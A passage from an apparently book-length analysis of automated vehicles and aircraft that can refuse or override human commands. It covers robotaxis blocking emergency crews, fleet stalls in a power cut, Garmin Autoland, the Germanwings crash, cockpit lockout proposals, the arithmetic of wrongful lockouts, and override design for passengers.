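A stopped car can also do harm. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco first recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department's total later reached 74. The cars had blocked crews, and some had driven into closed streets. One dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down the road. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured someone, but that is hard to show because doctors can rarely tell whether a two-minute ambulance delay contributed to a patient's death. Such a delay may well matter in a cardiac arrest, since the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 per cent with each minute before defibrillation.

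Driverless cars were still obstructing emergency crews in 2026. San Francisco's fire chief told federal officials that Waymo's cars were now often blocking fire stations, and that "Their default is to freeze", according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The head of the city's emergency management department described "backsliding". In Austin, a Waymo car picking up a passenger near a mass shooting blocked an ambulance on its way there, according to Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026).

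In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless cars. The extracts in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describe "a clear pattern" of cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and wrote that a car which cannot deal safely with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public".

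The agency promised to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes this as a deadline for presenting them. Human drivers who obstruct an ambulance can be fined or jailed, but Axios found it unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for doing the same. The agency is also updating its guidance, which may include chapters on emergency crews and on behaviour after a crash. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

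Waymo declined to comment to Axios, but it has made some changes. In June 2026 it recalled its software because of problems in motorway construction zones. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the update also improves how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in such a zone, and Waymo has given remote supervisors more ability to help there. These changes address only a small part of the fire chiefs' complaints. Waymo also offers free online training for emergency crews with the Governors Highway Safety Association. The training is useful, but firefighters who have to move a taxi still lose time they could spend fighting the fire.

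Programming the cars to stop less often would create other dangers. A month before the construction-zone recall, Waymo had recalled its software because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that they possibly couldn't cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software has to distinguish between situations where the car should stop, such as a flood, and those where it should move, such as when it's in a fire engine's path.

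Following instructions from people at the scene would help with this. Under draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles must have some way to detect and respond to officials' orders, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way", whether given by siren, loudspeaker or written sign. The maker may leave this to a remote supervisor or let the officer drive the car. California's emergency telephone line, described earlier, serves much the same purpose, and both depend on someone having time to use them.

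### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think the trouble starts with how engineers define safety, and they compare three standards. ISO 26262, the main one for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines harm as physical injury to people, and a hazard as a source of harm caused by a malfunction. ISO 21448 adds hazards caused by incomplete requirements or inadequate sensors when nothing is broken. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, but largely leaves the manufacturer to define what counts as safe.

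A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine fits badly into ISO 26262. The car stopped as its designers intended, so nothing malfunctioned, and it hit nobody. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, carmakers list hazards, reduce each risk to an acceptable level and then treat the vehicle as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or consider how unrelated hazards combine. It also relies on a human driver to notice when conditions are unsuitable. A driverless car has to recognise when it is outside its limits and respond acceptably, even if it got there without warning.

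They want definitions that cover these duties, along with legal and ethical constraints and the car's effect on the people and services around it. One of their examples is about who bears the risk. Of the 74 fire department reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency crews in the country. A company could show that its cars injure fewer people on average than human drivers do while still adding to the danger there.

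The existing terms may cover more than Koopman and Widen suggest. In its letter, NHTSA calls the failure to deal with emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses, so at least one regulator can fit a blocked ambulance into the current framework. Their broadest example is that robotaxis might draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, and so raise total deaths. That is a real concern for a city, but no test of a car could settle it, and a definition of "safe" that included it would be hard for any maker to meet or any authority to check. Their case is much more convincing for hazards that the cars create together.

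### When hundreds of cars stop at once

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation and affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out and waited with their hazard lights on for remote supervisors to confirm that they could cross. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars could handle these junctions, so requesting confirmation was a precaution, and it caused little trouble when only one car did it.

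An example with made-up numbers shows how it stopped being cheap. Suppose 70 supervisors each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 210 a minute. Each car drives for one minute between requests. Up to a point, every car gets its answer in 20 seconds. That point comes at 280 cars, which would make exactly 210 requests a minute. With more cars than that, the supervisors can't work any faster, so the extra cars only lengthen the queue. If *N* is the number of cars, each one waits about

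*N*/210 − 1 minutes

| Cars in the area | Wait for each answer | Share of cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 25 per cent |
| 280 | 20 seconds | 25 per cent |
| 500 | 83 seconds | 58 per cent |
| 829 | nearly 3 minutes | 75 per cent |

The last row uses the number of Waymo cars caught in the real outage. In this example, more than 600 of them would be stopped at any moment. In practice, requests would arrive unevenly, so queues would start to form with fewer than 280 cars. Traffic would add to the delays, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the cars behind it and any ambulance.

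Neither a test with one car nor a test with 200 would have revealed any of this, and such tests would also miss other failures with a shared cause. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stalled when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 stopped in its lane once every 1,000 hours, independently of the others, there would be about three such stops an hour, scattered around the city. A lost network, a faulty software update or an earthquake could cause hundreds in the same minute. An earthquake would also cut the power, overload the phone network and send out every ambulance in the city.

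Waymo responded to the power cut by telling its cars when there is a regional outage, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Telling cars about outages deals with the cause of the backlog, but only for dark signals. A more general rule might treat a surge of similar requests as a warning. If 20 cars send the same kind of request within a few minutes, the operator could stop sending cars into the area and direct those already there to park at the next safe place while the supervisors can still keep up.

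Cars that lose their connection can't receive such an order, so they would need to know in advance where to go. Each car could keep a list of nearby places to park and drive to one when the connection fails. The lists should differ so that the cars don't all head for the same street. Regulators could test this before licensing a large fleet by asking the operator to simulate a loss of power and phone service across a whole district and count how many cars end up stopped in a traffic lane.

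## Landing an aircraft without its pilot

A driverless car can end its trip early by braking to a stop in a few seconds, but an airliner in cruise is usually more than twenty minutes from the ground and has no safe state to fall back on until it gets there. It has to avoid mountains and storms, find an open runway that is long enough, slow down, lower its wheels and flaps, and land.

Landing requires an accurate measurement of height. On the usual approach path, 3 degrees below horizontal, an aircraft flying at 100 knots sinks at about 530 feet per minute and must raise its nose in a flare just before touchdown. Each metre of error in the measured height moves the point where the path meets the ground by 1/tan 3°, or about 19 metres. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s, but their pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and watch the instruments, all of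 which an emergency system has to do alone.

### Garmin's Autoland

The avionics maker Garmin sells a system that does this on small aircraft. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it, from piston-engined models to twin-engine jets, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. An emergency landing goes roughly like this:

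1. **Trigger.** Anyone on board can press a button. The Epic E1000 AX has several around the cabin, as Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, reports. The system also starts by itself if the pilot stops responding, for example from lack of oxygen (AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025)).
2. **Choice of runway.** The software compares the airports within range by runway length, weather, wind, terrain and remaining fuel. The runway needs a satellite-guided approach that gives height as well as direction.
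3. **Radio calls.** A synthetic voice tells controllers and nearby pilots where the aircraft is and where it will land. The transponder sends the emergency code, and the screens tell passengers what is happening.
4. **Descent.** The autopilot steers around high ground and bad weather while an automatic throttle controls the speed. If the aircraft is too high, it circles to lose height.
5. **Landing.** The system extends the flaps and wheels. Near the ground, a radar altimeter measures the height directly, which removes most of the error described above.
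6. **Stop.** The aircraft brakes on the runway and shuts down its engines, so that people can get out safely.

A pilot can cancel the automatic landing at any time by pressing the autopilot button on the panel or the disconnect button on the controls. This makes a mistaken activation easy to correct, whether a passenger pressed the activation button in a panic or the software wrongly detected that the pilot was incapacitated.

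### The first real emergency

The first recorded emergency use of Autoland was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system activated itself, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it without injuring anyone. According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft was built in 1984 and had received Autoland only in February 2025.

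Early reports and the aircraft's own radio calls described the pilots as incapacitated, according to Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real-World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both had remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025)). They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator explained that they were in cloud and icing over mountains, and that they could not use only some of Autoland's functions and do the rest themselves.

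The aircraft was flown to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, according to *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025). That is low enough to fly without cabin pressure, which fits the operator's account.

One landing is weak evidence of how reliable Autoland is, but this one shows that the software can respond to two busy pilots as if they were unconscious. The error did no harm because the pilots could have cancelled the landing and chose not to. If the system had locked them out, they would have had to accept the landing even if they disagreed with it.

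### When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link

Operators of uncrewed aircraft program a similar plan before take-off in case the aircraft loses its radio link to the pilot on the ground. A small drone typically hovers for a few seconds in case the link returns, then flies back to its starting point and lands. A large one follows a stored route to a place where it can circle while its crew try to reconnect. If they fail, it flies on to a chosen landing site. In the United States, an aircraft that has lost its link transmits transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers, who can keep other traffic away if they know its route.

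A stored route may be useless if the drone also develops a fault and can't reach the landing site. AERTEC's *Artificial intelligence project applied to in-flight safety* describes tests of an alternative on the company's Tarsis drone. The team simulated a loss of communications followed by an emergency. The software used images from the drone's sensor to find possible landing areas, and the drone flew to the safest one.

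Sometimes the safest option is to bring the aircraft down deliberately by stopping its motors or releasing a parachute, which engineers call flight termination. This makes sense when nobody is on board, the aircraft is about to leave the area its operator has cleared, and the ground below is empty.

The operator has to act early. A drone flying 120 metres up at 20 m/s falls for about 5 seconds after its motors stop and travels roughly 100 metres further, ignoring air resistance. A two-second delay in stopping the motors adds 40 metres. A parachute softens the impact, but at a sink rate of 5 m/s the drone takes 24 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind carries it about 190 metres.

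In July 2019 a 95 kg drone, a prototype of a racing aircraft, stopped responding to its operator at Goodwood in southern England, and the kill switch had no effect when he used it. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It then crashed in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. EU product rules now require certain classes of drone to have a way to end the flight that works independently of the autopilot.

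A termination command sent by radio can fail along with the link. Engineers can avoid this by making the motors stop whenever a separate signal disappears, but then anyone who jams that signal can bring down a healthy aircraft.

### Germanwings 9525

An aircraft with passengers can't use flight termination, so it has to land even if the person at the controls is the danger. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until he was alone in the cockpit and then flew it into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. France's accident investigators give the sequence in the BEA's *Final Report* (2016):

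| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 09:30:53 | The selected altitude changes from 38,000 feet to 100 feet |
| 09:33:47 | A controller asks about the aircraft's altitude and gets no answer; it is at 30,000 feet |
| 09:34:31 | Someone in the cabin uses the door buzzer |
| 09:35:32 | The first knocks on the door |
| 09:39:30 | The first violent blows on the door |
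| 09:40:41 | The ground-proximity warning starts |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The co-pilot selected 100 feet, the lowest altitude setting on an A320. The autopilot reduced the engines to idle and descended toward that altitude without accounting for the terrain, and it stayed engaged until impact. The co-pilot had tried the same setting several times on the previous flight, while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

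The cockpit door prevented a rescue. Crew outside could enter an emergency code to open the door after 15 seconds, unless the pilot inside moved a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes. Designers had strengthened these doors after the attacks of 2001 to keep hijackers out, but the BEA notes that a door cannot address a risk that could be present on both sides.

A simple interlock could make the autopilot reject any altitude below the terrain ahead, except on an approach to a runway. It would be useful for catching mistyped altitudes, but it would hardly slow down a pilot who meant to crash, because he could switch off the autopilot and push the stick forward. The BEA lists a 1994 case in which a Royal Air Maroc captain did much the same with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people.

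### Locking out the cockpit

To stop such a pilot, the system would have to ignore the cockpit controls. Boeing patented an autopilot of this kind in 2006. A button pressed by the crew, pressure on the cockpit door, or a signal from the ground could trigger it, and it would then fly the aircraft to an airport and land. Like Soft Walls, it would have no off switch in the cockpit, and nobody on board could reach its power supply.

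A European project called SOFIA took the idea further between 2006 and 2010. Nine organisations, including Thales and the German air traffic control agency DFS, designed a system that would take control of an airliner from hijackers and land it at a secure airport. *SOFIA Final Publishable Activity Report* (Bueno, 2010) describes three ways of choosing the route. The aircraft could plan it alone, agree on it with people on the ground, or receive it from a military aircraft flying nearby.

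DFS controllers tried versions of the first two in a simulator, with a flight from Sion to Milan that the system diverted to Turin:

| Version | What controllers found |
|---|---|
| Aircraft plans alone, no data link | They could only react, had to close the whole sector and judged it unsafe |
| Aircraft plans alone and transmits its plan | They could handle other traffic almost normally; most preferred this |
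| Controllers plan and the aircraft checks | Just as safe, but with more work for them |

As in the lost-link case, controllers cared more about knowing the plan than about making it. When they did not know the plan, they wanted the aircraft to circle for at least 15 minutes first so that they could clear the airspace.

SOFIA also flew its software on two small aircraft, with pilots on board as a safeguard. Neither aircraft landed automatically. Their owners would not risk it, and the team concluded that a safe final approach needed better position measurement and an automatic flare. On one aircraft, the guidance became unstable if it started on a heading too far from the planned one. The team avoided such headings in the test flights instead of fixing the problem.

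According to SOFIA's safety assessment, an accidental activation would never be catastrophic. That is hard to reconcile with the same assessment's description of landing safely without a data link as very difficult. An accidental lockout could also happen on a flight that already has a problem. To keep useful information from hijackers, SOFIA's screens would show only which mode the system was in, so a legitimate crew would not get that information either. Once the system had control, no pilot could step in if part of it failed.

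### Taking over from the ground

Three weeks after the Germanwings crash, the head of DFS, Klaus Dieter Scheurle, said it might be time to reconsider systems that let people on the ground take control in an emergency. He thought it could take a decade to develop one for passenger jets, according to the Associated Press' *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015). He also told reporters he "wouldn't say it's the simplest solution", The Japan Times reported.

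The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, replied that people could abuse remote control and that only the pilots had all the information. Its British counterpart, BALPA, warned that any remote link would be vulnerable. NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, made both points and asked who would be accountable and what would justify a takeover. It feared that remote control could create problems "even greater than the one it seeks to solve". Bill Waldock, a professor of safety science, said in Scientific American's *Can Airlines Protect Passengers from Malfunctions and Misuse?* that the biggest worry was "the bad guys" taking remote control.

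The objection about the link is strong against letting anyone on the ground fly the aircraft, because a single successful attack could affect many airliners, whereas a murderous pilot can crash only one. The objection is much weaker against the version that SOFIA's controllers preferred, in which the aircraft transmits its plan but need not accept any commands. NATS was not quite right to describe SOFIA as letting controllers take over, because even in the versions where people on the ground supplied a route, the aircraft checked it and flew itself.

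An on-board trigger would also be less attractive to attackers, because a hijacker who pressed it would only send the aircraft to an airport where the police were waiting. False GPS signals could still mislead the system, as they could mislead Soft Walls.

In this case the pilot in the cockpit was causing the danger, so the claim that pilots have all the information seems odd. But controllers would have struggled to recognise the danger, because a crew that has put on masks after losing cabin pressure also descends fast and may not answer the radio. Such a crew normally levels off at around 10,000 feet. Based on the recorded heights, Flight 9525 probably passed that level about a minute and a half before it hit the mountain. A controller who waited until then to rule out a pressure failure would have had very little time to act.

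The captain knew much sooner. When the first knocks came, the aircraft was still at about 23,000 feet, and a button in the cabin could have saved it. The strongest version of the proposal would let a locked-out pilot start an automatic landing, perhaps with a fingerprint as well as a code. To limit wrongful lockouts, the system could work only when the other pilot was alone in the cockpit. With that limit, it would not have helped on the Royal Air Maroc flight, where both pilots were inside. It would also need control of the engines and fuel, which carries the dangers described earlier.

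Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed on the Hudson, objected to replacing pilots altogether rather than to ground takeover in particular. In *Technology Cannot Replace Pilots* (2015), he argued that software can do only what its designers foresaw, and that each added layer brings new ways to fail. On that flight he had 208 seconds, and he judged by looking out of the window that both nearby runways were slightly too far away. An automatic system that could land only on runways would have had none within reach.

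That is a good reason not to leave everything to software, but a weaker argument against a system that acts only when someone reports a rogue pilot. Sullenberger conceded that technology might have prevented the Germanwings crash. He doubted it would prevent the next unexpected event, and thought people should do the flying while machines monitor them. A monitor that can only give warnings would not have stopped the co-pilot, who ignored the ground-proximity warning for 25 seconds.

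Later research has mostly assumed that the pilot is ill, which avoids having to decide whether the pilot or the machine is right. The European project Safeland studied how controllers or a pilot on the ground could help land a single-pilot aircraft after its pilot became incapacitated, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European research Safeland project releases first public deliverable for landing incapacitated aircraft*.

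### Do airliners already have one?

No airliner in service is known to have a system that can lock out its crew and land. The Airbus A350 can descend automatically if cabin pressure fails and the pilots do not respond, but it does not select an airport or land without them. Airbus has tested automatic diversion and landing on an A350 test aircraft. These functions are also meant for crews who can no longer fly.

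Boeing has patented an autopilot for flying an airliner remotely, but a company can patent something without building it. Malaysian investigators reported in 2018 that Boeing had not installed this system or any other means of flying an airliner remotely. They had looked into the claim, which some people believe, that airliners secretly carry the autopilot and that someone used it to take Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in March 2014. They found no evidence of a remote takeover.

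Boeing would have a motive to deny having such a system, so its word alone should not settle the matter. But keeping one secret on this scale is implausible. The system would need its own power supply and connections to the engines and flight controls, and one of the mechanics who take these aircraft apart for inspection at hundreds of airlines, working from detailed wiring diagrams, would probably have noticed it. SOFIA's engineers, who were well placed to know what was possible, also did not expect their own system to be usable before 2025.

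### What regulators did instead

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant can enter the cockpit and open the door if the other pilot tries to keep people out. The BEA thought the rule would make suicide harder but not prevent it, and warned that it also lets another person into the cockpit. EASA relaxed the advice in 2016, leaving airlines to assess the risk themselves, and German airlines dropped the rule the following year.

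The BEA considered fingerprint locks and a cockpit with its own toilet, but did not recommend changing the door because it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat. Its eleven recommendations all concerned pilots' health and the rules around it. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but neither the airline nor the authorities knew. Germany's confidentiality rules gave doctors little guidance on when they could report a dangerous patient. The co-pilot also had reasons to keep quiet, since he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his future income.

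Medical rules normally tolerate a risk of about 1 per cent a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that this reasoning fails if the sick pilot is trying to crash, and suggested a target at least a hundred times lower for mental illness of that kind. It doubted that doctors could meet that target, because serious psychosis is hard to predict and patients can hide it.

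EU rules in force since February 2021 require airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before employing them and to give them access to peer support programmes. The rules also introduced random alcohol testing of crews. Support programmes may help most, because a pilot who expects treatment and a route back to work has less reason to hide an illness. But these programmes rely on the pilot, or someone close to him, to ask for help.

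## Who has the last word

Designers of a vehicle that can refuse commands must also decide whether a person can override the refusal. An override lets a pilot disconnect faulty software, but it also lets a murderous pilot disconnect software that works. Without an override, a pilot can't overrule the software when it is wrong. Airbus controls respond the same way whatever the pilot's reasons. The captain of Qantas 72 had too little control over his Airbus, while the co-pilot of the Germanwings flight had too much control over his.

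### The captain and the driver in law

In the United States, section 91.3 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the captain "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules as far as needed to meet it, but the FAA can later ask for a written report. A captain who departs from a controller's clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

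The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, similarly gives the captain final authority over the aircraft. It allows departures from the rules of the air when they are "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", as quoted in *Pilot in command (PIC)*.

These provisions concern rules and other people's instructions. They don't require manufacturers to build aircraft that carry out every movement of the stick, and airliners with hard limits have flown under them since 1988. A system that locked the crew out of the controls would be a much bigger step, because the captain would still be responsible for an aircraft they could no longer fly. Lawmakers would have to decide who is in command during a lockout.

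The main treaty for drivers is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States has not joined. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Two amendments have loosened this requirement.

The first is the 2016 amendment on assistance systems. Under its text, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), a system must let the driver override it or switch it off only if it does not meet the UN's technical rules, so the convention does not guarantee drivers an override. If a UN rule allowed automatic braking that the accelerator could not cancel, a car built to that rule would comply with the convention.

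The second amendment added Article 34 bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. Under this article, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operation. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) limits this to the territory of a country that has such rules, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a human driver in another.

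The article does not specify who can overrule the car once it has no human driver. Each country decides that for itself, as Germany did when it let both remote supervisors and passengers deactivate the system.

### How rare would wrongful lockouts have to be?

A system that could lock out an airliner's cockpit controls and land the plane by itself would prevent some deliberate crashes. It would also sometimes take control from an honest crew, and some of those flights would crash.

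Let *N* be the number of flights a year and *D* the number of deliberate crashes there would be without the system. The system stops a share *s* of these. It wrongly locks out the crew on a fraction *r* of flights, and each wrongful lockout has a chance *c* of ending in a crash. The system then prevents *Ds* crashes a year and causes *Nrc*, so it does net good only if

*r* < *Ds* / (*Nc*)

Suppose there are 40 million flights and 0.5 deliberate crashes a year, a system stops 80 per cent of those crashes, and a wrongful lockout has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a crash. The system would prevent 0.4 crashes a year, and four wrongful lockouts a year would cause as many. For the system to prevent more crashes than it causes, wrongful lockouts must therefore be rarer than one in 10 million flights.

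Better figures exist for two of these inputs, but the other two are guesses. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. Global News' *How many times has a pilot intentionally brought down a plane?* reports that the Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of accidents, had recorded eight pilot suicides on commercial airliners from 1976 to 2015. That is about 0.2 a year.

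| Inputs | Wrongful lockouts must be rarer than one in |
|---|---|
| Illustrative figures above | 10 million flights |
| Same, but 0.2 deliberate crashes a year | 25 million flights |
| Same, but the system stops only 40 per cent | 20 million flights |
| Same, but 1 per cent of wrongful lockouts end in a crash | 1 million flights |
| Same, but 50 per cent of wrongful lockouts end in a crash | 50 million flights |
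| Sourced figures for flights and deliberate crashes | 24 million flights |
| Sourced figures, 40 per cent stopped, 50 per cent end in a crash | 240 million flights |

Smithsonian Magazine explains that the number of deliberate crashes is uncertain because intent is hard to prove when the pilot left no note and told nobody. American investigators judged the 1997 crash of a SilkAir flight in Indonesia to be suicide, while the Indonesian authorities left the cause undetermined. *800 Lives Lost* (Petersen, 2025) ranks pilot suicide as the second most common cause of airliner crashes since 2014. But the Germanwings crash, the clearest case in that period, killed 150 people, so most of the 800 deaths in the title must come from less certain cases.

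The 80 per cent may be too optimistic, because a pilot who cannot use the stick might use another control. Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) relays an investigation by the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which reported that a co-pilot disconnected the autopilot and forced the jet into a steep dive. Boeing captains who examined a passenger's video thought the emergency lighting might mean he had also shut down the engines. This is a press report, not an official finding. If he did shut down the engines, a lockout that left the fuel switches working might not have been enough.

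The chance that a wrongful lockout ends in a crash has the widest range. A healthy aircraft in good weather would probably land safely, but one that has just lost an engine might not. The software is also most likely to misjudge the crew during a confusing failure.

### Comparison with certification targets

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If flights last two and a half hours on average, that is one in 400 million flights, which is strict enough even for the last row of the table. A lockout that met this target would do more good than harm.

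But regulators might put a wrongful lockout in the next category down, "hazardous", on the grounds that most such flights would land safely. The target would then be about one wrongful lockout per 10 million flight hours, or one per 4 million flights. With the illustrative inputs, a system could meet that target and still cause more crashes than it prevented.

These targets also rest mostly on analysis. Engineers can estimate how often a part will break, but a design mistake has no such failure rate. The MCAS software passed certification and then brought down two 737 MAX aircraft before the fleet had made a million flights. The software error behind Qantas 72 was much rarer, causing one dive in about 28 million flight hours, or roughly 11 million flights. A lockout with an error that rare would barely break even on the illustrative inputs and would fall short on the sourced ones.

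A manufacturer could test the system by running it with no power over the controls and recording each time it would have locked out the crew. To be 95 per cent confident that wrongful lockouts would occur on fewer than one in 10 million flights, it would need about 30 million flights without recording one. A thousand airliners making four flights a day would take about 20 years to complete that many.

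The case for a full lockout therefore looks weak at present. The calculation also counts all crashes equally, though many people would think it worse for a manufacturer's software to overrule a competent crew and kill them than to fail to stop a murderer. But with a narrower trigger, such as the cabin button for a locked-out pilot described earlier, the software could go wrong on far fewer flights.

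### Ways to build an override

Designers can make an override harder to use without removing it. The common methods filter out different people.

| Design | Who or what it filters out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra force | Slips and half-conscious movements | Determined attackers, weak or injured operators |
| Delay | Impulses and misheard commands | Emergencies shorter than the delay |
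| A second person's consent | Someone acting alone | When nobody else is available |
| Refusal to move but never to stop | Most dangerous commands to a car | Aircraft in flight, places where staying is dangerous |
| Logging for later review | People who expect to answer for their actions | People who don't expect to survive |

Requiring **extra force** to override the system shows that the operator is determined, but not why. This method suits the F-16's automatic pull-up, described earlier. The force required must be low enough for a person to apply in an emergency. For example, the crew of the second 737 MAX that crashed could not turn the trim wheel.

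A delay is useful only if someone can do something with the time. A ten-second wait before a driver could switch off a speed limiter would do little harm and might give an angry driver time to calm down. The same wait before a driver could cancel automatic braking could kill someone trapped on a level crossing. On an airliner, a delay would need to come with an alarm outside the cockpit, since a pilot alone behind a locked door could simply wait it out.

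**A second person's consent** is the strongest protection against a lone attacker, but it has to be built into the controls because a colleague's presence is not enough. When the captain of Japan Airlines Flight 350 tried to crash into Tokyo Bay in 1982, the co-pilot and flight engineer were both in the cockpit but could not completely overcome him, according to *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*. If the aircraft had required two people to agree before carrying out the dangerous commands, they would not have had to overpower him.

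A rule that requires two people to consent to an override is hard to apply when one of them is unconscious or has left the cockpit. If the aircraft then lets one person override the software, an attacker only has to wait for the other to leave, but if it still requires two, a pilot whose colleague has collapsed cannot override faulty software. Someone on the ground could give the second consent, but that takes time, requires a radio link, and brings back the risk of a forged message.

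Under Germany's rule for driverless cars, a car can refuse a command to move but never a command to stop. More generally, a vehicle should obey any command that leads to a safer state and check any that leads away from one. An aircraft has no command as simple as "stop", but there are some it should hardly ever refuse, such as a command to restore fuel to an engine.

**Logging** does not obstruct the operator. The American rule for captains is similar in that the captain acts first and explains afterwards. Logging suits professionals who could lose their licence, but it would not have deterred the Germanwings co-pilot. The records also help engineers find false refusals.

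The choice of override should depend mainly on how much time an honest operator has. A driver who needs full power in a crowded street may have a second or two, so a designer can reasonably demand little more than a firm press and a record of it. A crew that wants to switch off a protection in cruise usually has minutes, enough for both pilots to confirm.

### A passenger who has to get out

Passengers in driverless cars don't have a captain's training or a driver's licence to lose. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (Philip Koopman, 2022) discusses what they should be able to override. A passenger may need to escape a cabin fire or a threatening fellow passenger, but another may want to stop the car to block traffic or get out on a bridge with no pavement.

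Some passengers will instead need a car to move when its software would stop it. A driver whose car is under attack at a red light can drive off and take responsibility for the consequences. A passenger might also want to keep going when a supposed police officer signals the car to stop, at least until an emergency dispatcher confirms that the officer is genuine. Koopman's hardest case is a wildfire, in which a car may be instructed not to drive through heavy smoke even though that may be the only way out of a burning town.

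The rule that a car may refuse to move but never refuse to stop fails when a fire may be approaching, because staying is the dangerous choice. Suppose driving out through the smoke carries a 5 per cent chance of death, and staying carries a 50 per cent chance if the fire arrives and none if it doesn't. With these made-up figures, the car should leave if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the fire will arrive. When a refusal could be this deadly, fairly weak evidence should be enough to override it.

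The override could lift only the ban on driving into smoke and leave the collision check running, so that the car still drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. This would also protect firefighters and people fleeing on foot, who have not agreed to take any risk.

Koopman thinks an eight-year-old probably should not be able to get out in the middle of a motorway to avoid going to school. A 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand a stop before floodwater, or to leave a smoke-filled cabin with a younger sibling. But an eight-year-old alone in that cabin would need to get out just as urgently, so a smoke detector seems a better basis for allowing an exit than the passenger's age.

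A workable rule would treat requests to stop differently from requests to drive on. Anyone, including a child, could ask the car to stop. German law sets no minimum age for passengers who deactivate the car. The car would choose where to stop and keep the doors locked until it was stationary. If it detected smoke, it would stop as soon as it could and unlock the doors at once. It would need some supporting evidence, such as an evacuation order or smoke on the cameras, before agreeing to drive on into danger, especially if a child asked.

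Koopman raises the possibility of disabling the override for drunk adults, or of making it illegal for them to ride in a car that has one. A ban would discourage one of the best uses of a driverless car, which is taking drunk people home. If the override only tells the software to stop or to leave, a drunk passenger's slow reactions don't matter, because the software still does the driving. But a drunk passenger should not be able to use an emergency steering wheel.

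Remote staff could judge doubtful requests, but Koopman points out that they are expensive and that passengers might have to wait for them. A wildfire could create a backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut. Staff approval should therefore not be the only way to get an override.

### Refusals that come with reasons

A passenger needs to know what caused a refusal to contest it sensibly. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine's ability to refuse is meaningless unless it can also justify the refusal. They say the justification should explain why the machine could not have decided otherwise. They also sort refusals by whether the user may overrule them. Their categories are below, with examples for a driverless taxi.

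| Reason for refusing | Example | May the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | The battery is empty | No |
| Unsafe for the user | The road ahead may flood | Yes |
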